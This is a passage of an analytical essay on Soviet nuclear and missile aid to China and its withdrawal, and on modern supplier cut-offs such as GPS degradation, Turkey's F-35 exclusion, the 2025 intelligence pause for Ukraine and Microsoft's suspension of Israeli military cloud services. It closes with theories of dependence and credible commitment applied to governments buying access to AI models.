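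Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev was repaying Mao. The dates support this, but they cite no document in which he gave this reason, and Soviet aid had begun to grow before June. They attribute the March missile agreement largely to Chinese help during the Polish and Hungarian crises of October 1956. The historian Victor Gobarev argued in 1999 that Khrushchev acted from a romantic belief in world revolution and in China as his most important ally. Gobarev's account explains less, because Khrushchev presumably held the same beliefs in 1954, when he refused to help with weapons.

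The two governments signed the New Defence Technical Accord on 15 October 1957. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its drawings. It would also sell China uranium enrichment equipment, supply the uranium hexafluoride gas used in enrichment, and help design a test site. For the missile programme, it promised samples, technical documents and engineers. It refused to provide technical material on nuclear-powered submarines. An additional agreement in September 1958 set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for the industrial projects.

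Khrushchev could make this promise without asking a legislature, so China got an answer within weeks. Eisenhower had to persuade Congress to amend the McMahon Act before he could help Britain. But Khrushchev's promise depended on his view of his own interests, and by 1959 his position at home was secure.

### What the experts could teach

Soviet deliveries after October 1957 were substantial. In December 1957, two trains with a total of 60 wagons brought R-2 missiles and their equipment to the Chinese border, and 103 Soviet specialists taught Chinese soldiers to use them. By July 1958, the number of proficient soldiers had reached 1,357. The Soviet army had already retired the R-2, but Qian Xuesen, the American-trained engineer who headed China's missile academy, told the soldiers that a first-generation missile would help them "avoid detours". The research reactor and cyclotron were complete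 in 1958. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles arrived in November of that year, and in October 1959 a Soviet-trained Chinese crew shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance aircraft over Beijing.

Moscow was more careful with the bomb itself. In 1958 it sent weapons designers to lecture in China, among them Evgeny Negin, a senior figure at the main Soviet weapons laboratory. Each could discuss only the part of a 1951 bomb that he had been responsible for, and Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design. The lectures were still useful, because the visitors explained critical mass, the explosive charge and the automatic devices inside the casing.

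Soviet experts were often unsure what they could tell the Chinese. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership, some advisers had received no instructions on this. Afraid of punishment, they said little or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. General Aleksandr Savel'ev, a missile expert, had instructions to lecture only on equipment that China already possessed. When he asked Moscow about going further, his commander told him not to answer Chinese questions.

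Khrushchev later claimed that the Soviet Union had kept no secrets from China. Nie complained that Moscow passed on outdated equipment to stay well ahead. The evidence mostly favours Nie, although an outdated design was still very valuable to a country with no missile or bomb of its own.

### Why the bomb never arrived

On 24 April 1958 Khrushchev assured Zhou that a Soviet agency would deliver the sample bomb quickly. Relations worsened that summer. Moscow proposed a long-wave radio station in China to communicate with its submarines, and a joint submarine fleet. Mao saw both as attempts to gain military control on Chinese soil. On 23 August China resumed shelling Jinmen without consulting Moscow.

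Khrushchev had reason to be angry, because he had publicly promised China nuclear protection during the crisis, and the risks China was taking could have drawn the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. A smaller dispute over an American Sidewinder missile made things worse. A Taiwanese aircraft had fired the missile, which landed in China without exploding, and Soviet engineers wanted to examine it. China delayed for months, then delivered it badly reassembled and without its guidance sensor. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of material on the R-12, a newer Soviet missile.

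Gobarev thought that Khrushchev had come to fear a Chinese nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Mao had spoken casually about nuclear war, telling communist leaders in Moscow in November 1957 that half of mankind might die and the other half would remain. Aid continued normally for months afterwards, so the remark alone did not end it. After Soviet experts left China in 1960, Soviet foreign ministry officials compiled examples of Chinese statements about the usefulness of nuclear war, according to the Wilson Center. That collection is better evidence of how Moscow justified the break than of why it happened.

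Moscow did not immediately cancel its aid over the shelling of Jinmen. It signed the additional agreement on nuclear plants during the crisis, and in October 1958 it again promised to deliver the sample bomb, but in practice it stalled. Soviet officials asked China to build a secure storeroom for the bomb, then found the security inadequate, and China improved it until Soviet inspectors approved. According to an oral history in a Russian journal, the bomb and its documents sat in sealed railway wagons for about six months, guarded day and night, while nobody gave the order to send them. Eventually a deputy minister telephoned the Central Committee, the Soviet party's governing body, to ask for a decision.

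The decision came in a letter of 20 June 1959, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959). The Soviet leaders explained that they were close to an agreement with the United States and Britain to ban nuclear tests. The West might abandon the talks if it discovered that China was receiving a sample bomb, and it could accuse Moscow of breaking the ban if China later carried out a test. Soviet experts would keep helping China build its nuclear industry, which needed at least two more years to produce bomb material. China would not need the drawings until then, and the two governments could decide at that point what to do. The Soviet leaders also said that their nuclear weapons would protect China if war broke out.

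This argument made sense for a supplier that wanted a test ban. Shen and Xia nevertheless treat the decision mainly as a consequence of the deteriorating alliance, and there is good evidence for that. After the crisis, Khrushchev's view of when China should master atomic technology was "the later the better" unless relations improved. The two explanations are compatible, since the quarrel made him reluctant to send the bomb and the test-ban talks gave him another reason to withhold it, one that was more diplomatic to state in a letter.

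China had its own grievance, because it had a signed agreement and had met the extra security demands. When Moscow asked in 1959 for China's views on the spread of nuclear weapons, Beijing replied that it expected the Soviet Union to keep its agreements and provide equipment for the "final products". Khrushchev was now asking China to delay its weapons for the sake of a treaty among three countries that already had them.

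The letter did not end all military aid. In February 1959 the Soviet Union had agreed to sell China five types of naval vessel with their blueprints, and in September Khrushchev approved sending six more defence specialists. Shen and Xia believe that he meant the letter as a warning rather than a break in cooperation. Chinese leaders took the letter as a reason to proceed alone. In July 1959 Zhou told the ministry in charge of the programme that China would start "from the very beginning" and spend eight years developing a bomb. The project later received the code name 596, after the letter's date of June 1959.

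### The recall of the experts

After Khrushchev and Mao quarrelled in October 1959, Soviet help slowed further. By February 1960 the Chinese embassy in Moscow was reporting that requests about nuclear weapons met with delay, indifference or refusal. In March the Soviet party leadership tightened the secrecy rules for its scientists abroad.

Nie advised Mao in early July 1960 to stop pressing the Soviets for aid. He thought repeated requests made China look desperate and encouraged the Soviets to withhold more. He recommended that China ask once for what it was owed under the agreements, keep a record of refusals and carry out its own obligations exactly. Zhou added that China should buy what it could from Western countries and acquire the rest "through other means".

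The withdrawal took about three months. In June Moscow recalled its experts from the atomic energy institute. The five installing equipment at the Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant left on 8 July, and by 23 August every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

The Soviet Union and China had planned 30 nuclear industrial projects. By September 1960 only nine were complete. Sixteen had finished or nearly finished mechanical designs, and thirteen had all or nearly all of their equipment. Nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start again because they had not mastered the technology that a half-built plant depended on.

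Mao played down a serious loss when he told a party meeting on 18 July 1960 that if Khrushchev had handed over advanced technology, "it would have been a difficult debt to repay". A year later the Central Committee had to fill the gaps from other parts of the economy. It ordered the transfer of 86 senior scientific and industrial specialists to the nuclear ministry, and told other ministries to give up two technical schools and an experienced team of mine-shaft workers.

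### How much the aid and its withdrawal mattered

China's official histories stress that Soviet support was incomplete and that Chinese scientists had to build the bomb themselves. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, questions this view, which he finds widely accepted in both Japan and China. *China Builds the Bomb*, by Lewis and Xue, takes a middle position. According to Publishers Weekly's review, it found the Soviet role critical in the first stages but credited the Chinese with most of the work.

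Shen and Xia go further and argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. This is compatible with Lewis and Xue's findings, because Soviet help could be indispensable even if it made up a minority of the work. China was poor, faced a Western trade embargo and had very few nuclear scientists. It could not have obtained reactors, enrichment equipment and hundreds of instructors from anyone else in the 1950s.

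China also had some help from outside the Soviet Union. Qian Sanqiang, who led much of the early research, had worked for over a decade under the French physicists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, according to the Nuclear Museum. In 1951 Irène Joliot-Curie gave a Chinese radiochemist ten grams of radium. Contacts like these gave China a few excellent scientists but could not give it a nuclear industry.

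The most sceptical assessment, TDHJ's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, rejects Soviet claims to have saved China at least 15 years and calls the aid a hindrance in the longer term. It relies on research by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who showed that Soviet help was very uneven. In their account, the Soviet Union transferred advanced technology for the research reactor, but not for the gaseous diffusion plant that enriched uranium or for the barriers inside it, which separate lighter uranium from heavier. China also had to solve many problems on its own to build a plant for nuclear fuel elements.

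These gaps show that the aid was worth less than Moscow claimed, but not that China would have done better without it. Even a half-built plant may save years compared with an empty site. The argument that the aid hindered China is stronger where engineers had planned around Soviet parts that never came, or had got used to waiting for instructions. Nie wrote of a "psychology" of dependence, but he also said that Soviet aid had helped China to master technology quickly.

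The withdrawal probably delayed China's first bomb test by about three years at most. In June 1959 Soviet experts thought that China needed at least two more years to produce bomb material, so it could hardly have tested a bomb before the second half of 1961, even with the drawings. It tested one on 16 October 1964. The delay caused by the withdrawal may well have been shorter, because the Soviet estimate was a minimum and the terrible famine of those years would have slowed the programme anyway. Zhou's eight-year plan of 1959 had pointed to 1967, so China recovered faster than its leaders expected.

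The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962), similarly judged that by mid-1960 the Chinese programmes were probably advanced enough to survive a complete halt in Soviet aid. The analysts admitted that they knew little about the kind and amount of that aid, and they thought Chinese missile work had so far consisted largely of copying Soviet missiles.

Moscow could not recover the documents that Chinese engineers had already copied and studied, although Soviet engineers could carry away the blueprints in their own offices and Moscow could keep undelivered drawings in a railway wagon. China also still had its sample missiles, the manuals and the people who had trained on them. It successfully launched its first short-range ballistic missile on 5 November 1960, less than three months after the last Soviet nuclear experts had left. Some 260 Chinese had received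 training and experience in nuclear engineering and design. By early 1960, before the recall, the weapons designers at Beijing's Ninth Institute had begun to explore how an atomic bomb works, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the decision to withhold the sample bomb a "blunder", saying it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow without leverage. He was writing with hindsight, and delivering the bomb would not necessarily have made Mao more cooperative. Mao had accepted generous aid in 1957 and still shelled Jinmen without warning in 1958. But Moscow had little left to offer after it also withdrew its experts.

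The refusal was meant to discipline the alliance, but it also damaged it. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* counts the refusal among the most important causes of the conflict between the two communist governments, while Shen and Xia see the damage to the alliance as the reason for the refusal. The two seem to have reinforced each other. When the Soviet Union signed a partial test-ban treaty with the United States and Britain in 1963, China denounced it as "a big fraud", according to *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*.

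On 3 October 1964 a visiting Japanese politician asked Khrushchev whether China could test an atomic bomb. Khrushchev said it could, because the Soviet Union had provided much of the technology and equipment and had taught the Chinese how to build one. China tested a bomb thirteen days later, after Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from office.

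## Satellites, aircraft, intelligence and cloud services withdrawn from governments, 1990–2025

The Chinese engineers who lost their Soviet instructors in 1960 still had sample missiles, copied manuals and their own training. Governments have since come to rely on many capabilities that work only while the supplier keeps providing them, such as a satellite signal, a flow of intelligence, software for a fighter aircraft or storage in a company's data centre. The supplier can withdraw such a capability by stopping the service or letting it decline, without having to recover anything.

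### GPS and the decision to build Galileo

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces but let anyone use a civilian signal for free. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. From 1990 the military deliberately added errors to that timing, a practice called selective availability. Authorised military receivers held codes that removed the errors, and close allies could get these receivers. Everyone else, including American civilians, got the degraded signal without agreeing to any terms. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres, compared with about 20 metres once the practice ended, according to SpaceRef.

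The policy had practical problems. During the Gulf War of 1991, American troops were short of military receivers and many carried civilian ones, so the military switched the errors off for a time. Engineers also found a way to cancel the errors. A ground station at a precisely known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations, which corrected the errors the military was introducing.

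In 1996 President Clinton announced plans to end selective availability, the deliberate degradation of GPS signals, by 2006, with yearly reviews starting in 2000. He ended it after the first review, according to the official *GPS SA Event Talking Points*. The commercial case was strong, as the White House fact sheet *President Clinton* (2000) reported more than 4 million GPS users and projected that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) also gave a military reason. The United States had shown that it could deny GPS signals in a particular region when its security was at risk, so it no longer had to degrade them for every user.

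Seven years later, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced that the next generation of satellites would not have the degradation feature, so a later president could not switch it on in those satellites. Few suppliers have bound themselves so firmly. But the decision did not limit regional denial.

Selective availability was only part of Europe's reason for building Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, while the United States was still degrading the civilian signal, but EU governments did not release the main development money until March 2002, almost two years after the degradation had stopped. Their remaining objection was that the US defence department still decided what signal European ships and aircraft received, and Clinton's statement had confirmed that it could deny the signal by region. European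 governments also wanted work for their space industry and a service with guarantees for civil aviation, so Galileo might have gone ahead even if the civilian signal had always been accurate.

The United States opposed the plan at first. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers that Galileo's signals could interfere with a new American military signal. If the two overlapped, American forces could not jam Galileo in a war without also jamming their own signal. The two sides settled this in 2004 by agreeing on signal designs that kept the military signals apart. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, about 17 years after the Commission's proposal.

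The EU then set its own conditions as a supplier. Galileo has an encrypted signal for governments. Britain had helped to pay for and build Galileo, but after it voted to leave the EU, the EU would not let it keep its role in developing the secure parts of the system. In 2018 Britain announced that its armed forces would not use Galileo.

### Turkey and the F-35

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries. Turkey joined in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft and made more than 900 of their parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and the United States repeatedly warned Turkey that it could not have both. American officials feared that regularly operating the S-400's radar near F-35s would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft.

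Russia delivered the first S-400 parts to Turkey on 12 July 2019, and the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme five days later. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) described the S-400 as "a Russian intelligence collection platform" and said Washington had repeatedly offered to move Turkey to the front of the queue for Patriot, the American alternative. It also said other military cooperation would continue. The day before the removal, President Trump told reporters that the situation was "not fair" to either country, according to Daily Maverick (2019).

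The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called American fears about the S-400 baseless and complained that Washington had never answered its proposal for a working group with NATO. The complaint is partly fair, since a partner that had invested for 17 years could expect a joint technical assessment. But the American worry was reasonable, and a working group probably could not have recommended anything that left Turkey free to use the S-400 as it liked.

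Turkey had little to keep when the United States removed it from the F-35 programme in 2019. Its first aircraft were at a base in Arizona, where Turkish pilots were training, and they never left the United States. The US Air Force later bought eight jets built for Turkey. Removing Turkish companies from the supply chain took longer because the programme needed their parts. DW's *US removes Turkey from F-35 program* (2019) reported that Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, promised an "orderly wind-down" and expected to finish by March 2020. The programme kept using some Turkish parts for well over a year after that.

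Turkey kept the Russian S-400 system. In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency, and Congress barred F-35 deliveries while the system remained in the country. Turkey sped up work on its own fighter, Kaan, which first flew in February 2024 with American engines. In October 2025 it agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain. Turkey and the United States were still discussing a Turkish return to the F-35 programme at the end of that year.

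Countries that already have F-35s still depend on the United States for mission data, software upgrades and spare parts. Specialists, many of them at an air base in Florida, prepare the mission data, files that help the aircraft's sensors recognise radars and missiles. An air force that stopped receiving these files could still fly, but its pilots would be at greater risk as opponents introduced new equipment. Software upgrades add weapons and fix faults, so an aircraft without them also falls behind. Spare parts come from a shared international pool that American contractors manage. If a country lost access to the pool and its own stock ran out, mechanics would have to take parts from some aircraft to keep others flying, and within months the number of flyable aircraft could become quite small.

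None of this would let Washington stop an aircraft in flight or immediately ground it. In March 2025 a claim spread in Europe that the F-35 has a "kill switch" that could do so. The American programme office denied it and nobody has published evidence for it, but most buyers cannot rule it out because they cannot inspect all of the aircraft's software. The claim distracts from buyers' actual dependence on the United States, and a government preparing for a long dispute with Washington should worry first about spare parts.

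### Intelligence and satellite images for Ukraine, March 2025

Europeans took up the kill-switch claim that month largely because they had just seen the United States suspend support for a country at war. Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had quarrelled publicly in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025. Within days Washington paused military aid to Ukraine and then intelligence sharing.

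The US government stopped sharing some of its own intelligence with Ukraine and also cut off the country's access to commercial satellite images. Ukraine had received many of these images through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a US government portal that distributes images the government buys from companies such as Maxar. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the portal, told ABC News that it had suspended access under "the Administration's directive on support to Ukraine" (Seyler, 2025). Ukrainian users were notified that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request", according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*. Maxar stressed that its other customers' programmes had not changed, Arab News reported. Because the US government bought the images that Ukraine used through the portal, it could end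 Ukraine's access without making Maxar break a contract.

Some support continued. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing* reports that Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian troops relied on, remained available, and that American officials said they were not withholding information Ukraine needed to defend itself. The officials said Washington did not want to be seen helping Ukraine strike Russia while it was trying to mediate. This position was coherent for a mediator, but it harmed Ukraine. Malay Mail (2025) noted that Ukrainian forces had used the images to track Russian troops and check the results of their own strikes. Russia launched a large air attack the night after the portal closed.

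The intelligence pause lasted about six days. The Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* dates its start to 5 March. Okrainec (2025) gives 3 March, which is when the pause in military aid began, so she may have combined the two. On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire and the United States agreed to resume sharing. Ukrainian users reported the next day that the image portal was working again, about six days after they had lost access.

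The ceasefire condition on the intelligence emerged during the dispute and was not part of any earlier agreement. Ukraine met it at once. Okrainec reads the pause as pressure on Zelensky to agree to a ceasefire, which fits the order of events well. Ukraine probably had other reasons to accept, because refusing would have made it look like the obstacle to peace and put the much larger flow of weapons at risk.

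The effect on the battlefield is harder to establish. A Kyiv Independent article cites a Politico estimate that 80% of Ukraine's intelligence came from abroad, most of it from the United States. The article found that the pause significantly hampered Ukrainian operations, but none of its interviewees considered it an irreversible catastrophe. Ukraine still had its own drones, radio interception and help from other countries, and the Americans had never shared everything they knew. During the pause, Russian troops recaptured most of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. They had been closing in on the supply roads for weeks, so the pause may have worsened the Ukrainian retreat but is unlikely to have caused it.

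The interruption had lasting consequences. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Washington had threatened to cut intelligence and weapons again, this time to make Kyiv accept the outline of a peace plan. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron claimed that France now provided two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and a share of reports does not show how useful they are. American warnings of missile launches, for instance, are difficult for any European country to replace.

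### Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry

Governments made the decision in all these cases, but companies had also occasionally limited a foreign military's use of their services before 2025. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, said that in 2022 he declined a Ukrainian request to activate it near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Microsoft's decision in September 2025 is a clearer case because the company withdrew services that a military unit was already using, gave its reasons publicly, and acted under its own terms without a US government order.

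In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The two organisations then planned to move large volumes of intelligence material to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted by the Irish Examiner, describes how Unit 8200 collected the mobile phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and stored them so that officers could play them back and analyse them. According to several sources, the archive reached as much as 8,000 terabytes and was held in a data centre in the Netherlands. Fortune (2025) reported that the Israeli military also bought OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI responded that it had no partnership with Israel's military.

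Microsoft prohibits customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but it had trouble finding out whether any were doing so. In May 2025, after protests by its employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

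The Guardian published its joint investigation with two Israeli outlets on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The reviewers searched Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents rather than the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises not to look at customers' content in such investigations. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, concerning the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. Those commitments meant that Microsoft could hardly monitor compliance with a condition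 it could enforce within days.

Microsoft probably had motives besides privacy. Employees had disrupted its events and occupied Smith's office, and investors were asking questions. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* adds that the company is believed to have feared legal trouble in Europe, where the data was stored. These pressures don't make the stated reason false, but they help to explain why Microsoft acted that September on a principle that Smith traced back more than two decades.

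By then the unit had apparently moved its data out of the Netherlands. Sources told The Guardian that it did so in early August, within days of publication and about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement. Intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. If the account is right, Microsoft ended the unit's use of some tools but did not deprive it of any recordings.

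Amazon would have been an attractive choice. In 2021 it and Google won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Leaked finance ministry documents, described in a +972 Magazine article republished by The Wire, indicate that the contract forbids both companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials wanted protection against foreign courts and against companies that might give in to employees or shareholders. Microsoft reportedly lost the bid partly because it refused some of the terms. Google called the accusations false and told Engadget (*Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*) that a request for proposals does not reflect a final contract, but the journalists say the leak included a finalised version. Israel's finance ministry would not disclose the terms,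 but said that both companies are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", which is consistent with the leak.

Such a clause can make it expensive for a company to withdraw its service, but it could not release Amazon or Google from a US export order. It therefore protects Israel much better against a decision by the companies than against one by the US government.

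Microsoft's inquiry ended in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises stricter review before it signs national security contracts and closer oversight of employees with foreign security clearances. Microsoft also says it gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services in line with the terms. The head of Microsoft's Israeli office had left in May after a separate investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

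Globes reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units were estimated to have moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure from Microsoft to Amazon and Google in recent months. Microsoft still supplied mainly simpler products such as office software, and both sides reportedly wanted to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year.

Lawfare concludes from the episode that private companies can now use "kill switches" against a state's surveillance programmes. That is true of the services a company runs, but Unit 8200 was able to move elsewhere and apparently had time to do so.

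### Speed, notice and reversibility

| Case | Warning | How quickly it took effect | Reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPS accuracy | None to individual users | Continuous from 1990, with a wartime break | After ten years; later satellites lack the feature |
| Turkey and the F-35 | More than a year | Aircraft withheld at once; parts contracts ended over years | None by the end of 2025 |
| Intelligence and images for Ukraine | A few days at most | Hours for the image accounts | About six days |
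| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | About a week in private, after seven weeks of public allegations | Immediate for the disabled services | None announced; the unit had reportedly moved its data |

Each supplier could carry out its decision without the recipient's cooperation, but some recipients still had leverage. Turkey made parts that the programme needed, which slowed Turkey's removal, and Israel was a valuable customer that other companies were willing to serve.

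Advance notice helped only when the recipient was able and willing to act on it. Turkey had more than a year of warnings and could have cancelled the S-400, but it wanted the Russian system more than the F-35. Unit 8200 needed only days, because it could copy its recordings to another company's servers. A month's notice would not have helped Ukraine much, because old satellite images do not show where Russian troops are now.

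The fastest cut-off, Ukraine's, was also the easiest to reverse. Washington could reopen Ukraine's accounts as quickly as it had closed them, because in those six days nobody had reassigned the satellites or signed a contract that depended on Ukraine's absence. Turkey's exclusion became harder to reverse because new factories took over the parts, the US Air Force bought the aircraft and Congress wrote the exclusion into law. To readmit Turkey, an American president would now have to undo several decisions, some of which are outside the president's authority.

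## Theories of when supply promises hold

Turkey lost access to the F-35 in 2019 because it would not give up a Russian air-defence system, whereas Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal within a week of losing American intelligence. Ukraine had far more to lose than Turkey from a lasting break with Washington. Economists and political scientists have studied such differences since the 1940s, and their work helps explain when a supplier keeps its word.

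### Dependence as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman set out the conditions under which a state can use trade as an instrument of power. His central idea, which the economist Barry Eichengreen calls the "influence effect", was that a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more. The state may never need to interrupt trade, because partners who know they would suffer more have a reason to make concessions first.

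Hirschman also devised a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is. Its modern form adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares. A government that buys equally from four AI companies has a seemingly safe score of 0.25 by company. But if three of the companies are American, the score by country is 0.625, and one US export order could stop three quarters of the government's supply.

In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his earlier work for looking no further than such inequality. A small partner may work harder to escape than the large state works to prevent it, because the large state has many relationships to manage and the small partner concentrates on the one that threatens it. Britain spent a dozen years trying to recover American nuclear cooperation, which fits this pattern well.

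### Hold-up

A recipient can also become dependent by adapting its own operations to what it gets. This exposes it to what economists call the hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship and the other side then changes the terms. Suppose an agency can buy access to either of two equally good models for $4 million a year. It picks one and spends $6 million fitting its software and training to that model. If switching would mean spending the $6 million again, the developer can demand almost that much extra before the agency gains by leaving. An agency that foresees this will invest less than it otherwise would, or insist on a long contract. The contract gives only partial protection, because nobody can list in advance every way the service might change.

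*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to armed forces that buy commercial models. A supplier can suspend, narrow, reprice or delay access, and that possibility alone changes the bargaining once an institution has built its work around one family of models. An update can have a similar effect unintentionally. A buyer with no right to keep the old version may be left with a new one that refuses requests the old one accepted, or makes different mistakes.

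Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI: paying too much, receiving too little and losing access altogether. Being able to switch developers protects an importer from overpaying, but not from a cut-off by the supplier state. Importers may receive too little because hosted models run on computing power that the supplier might prefer to use for training or for customers at home. The supplier can cite a real or pretended shortage to justify diverting that computing power, and the importer cannot stockpile the service as it could stockpile oil.

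The supplier can also be exposed. A developer that builds a data centre abroad cannot move it, so the host government could change the terms once construction is finished. Leicht favours agreements that tie data-centre projects to guaranteed model access, which would put something at risk on both sides.

Hold-up was probably worse in the nuclear cases than it would be with AI. Chinese engineers could do little with plants designed around Soviet parts that never arrived, and Britain had cancelled its own missile before it lost Skybolt. An agency whose software doesn't depend on any one model can at least switch to another, although the replacement won't be as good if all the best models come from the same country.

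### Promises between governments

A government that suffers a hold-up by another government usually cannot sue in a court that can enforce its ruling, as a company often can. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out that formal contracts between governments may also be hard to accept for political and legal reasons. The supplier then has to make its promise believable in some other way.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Sincerity is not enough, because the supplier's interests may change between signing and delivery. Khrushchev may well have meant his 1957 promise of a sample bomb for China, but by 1959 he needed Mao less.

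Recipients also have a commitment problem. China could not guarantee that it would remain a Soviet ally once it had a nuclear bomb, and a cyber agency cannot prove that it will never use a model to attack. When a capability makes the recipient stronger, the supplier has to worry about what the recipient will want later. Hosted access reduces this worry because the supplier can close the account if the recipient's behaviour changes, but this ability also makes the supplier's promise of continued access less reliable.

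*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which analyses a race between states to build superintelligence, argues that no realistic commitment could change a state's calculations when its survival is at stake. If that is right, a supplier that comes to see a model as decisive for its survival will stop sharing it, regardless of what it has signed. A promise to help repair hospital software is much easier to keep. An argument that a model is dangerous can therefore also be a reason to doubt that anyone's access to it will last.

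### What the nuclear statistics can tell

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig collected data on what he called sensitive nuclear assistance. According to a review of his work in Pacific Affairs, he counted large transfers of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, help with weapons design, and the construction of plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. He left out research reactors, power reactors and equipment with both civil and military uses.

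Between 1945 and 2000, nine countries acquired nuclear weapons. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) classes three of them as recipients of sensitive assistance: Israel from France, China from the Soviet Union, and Pakistan from China. He compared their histories with those of states that got none, such as Egypt, which the Soviet Union and China both turned down. He then ran a statistical analysis of the whole period, controlling for other influences on a state's ability and desire to build a bomb. States that received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were states above a certain level of industrial development. He argues that assistance helps because a recipient can copy a proven design, learn from experienced engineers, save money and finish before other countries can stop it.

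Help of this kind was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting nuclear weapons. By Kroenig's count, six of the nine countries that got them did so without it. Pakistan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, but when Kroenig wrote, only North Korea had tested a device, and Libya had agreed to give up its programme.

In a companion article, *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) asked why states give sensitive nuclear assistance at all. He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, and found no support for economic motives. The more powerful a state was relative to the recipient, the less likely it was to help, since powerful states lose more when nuclear weapons spread. It was more likely to help if the two shared an enemy, or if it had little to fear from displeasing a superpower. *Why do states share nuclear secrets*, an extract published by Good Authority, adds that states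 relying on a superpower for their security are less likely to export. If the supplier mainly fears onward transfer, a protected ally could therefore be a safer recipient than an unaligned country.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of states, which the article's summary dates to 1950–2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially when they faced security threats. In his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann argued that civil cooperation gives a country trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a weapons programme more tempting. He also concluded that supplier states used civil aid to strengthen their allies, court the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, support other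 democracies. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* reports very little support for the rival view that norms and concern about proliferation explain who got help.

The Pacific Affairs review objects that any theory of proliferation rests on very few cases and that Kroenig's narrow definition leaves even fewer. His argument therefore depends heavily on how he interprets each case. His explanation of Soviet deliveries of enrichment equipment looks doubtful. He attributes them partly to Moscow's fear of an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, but Moscow had promised the equipment ten months before the crisis began. His list of recipients also omits Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

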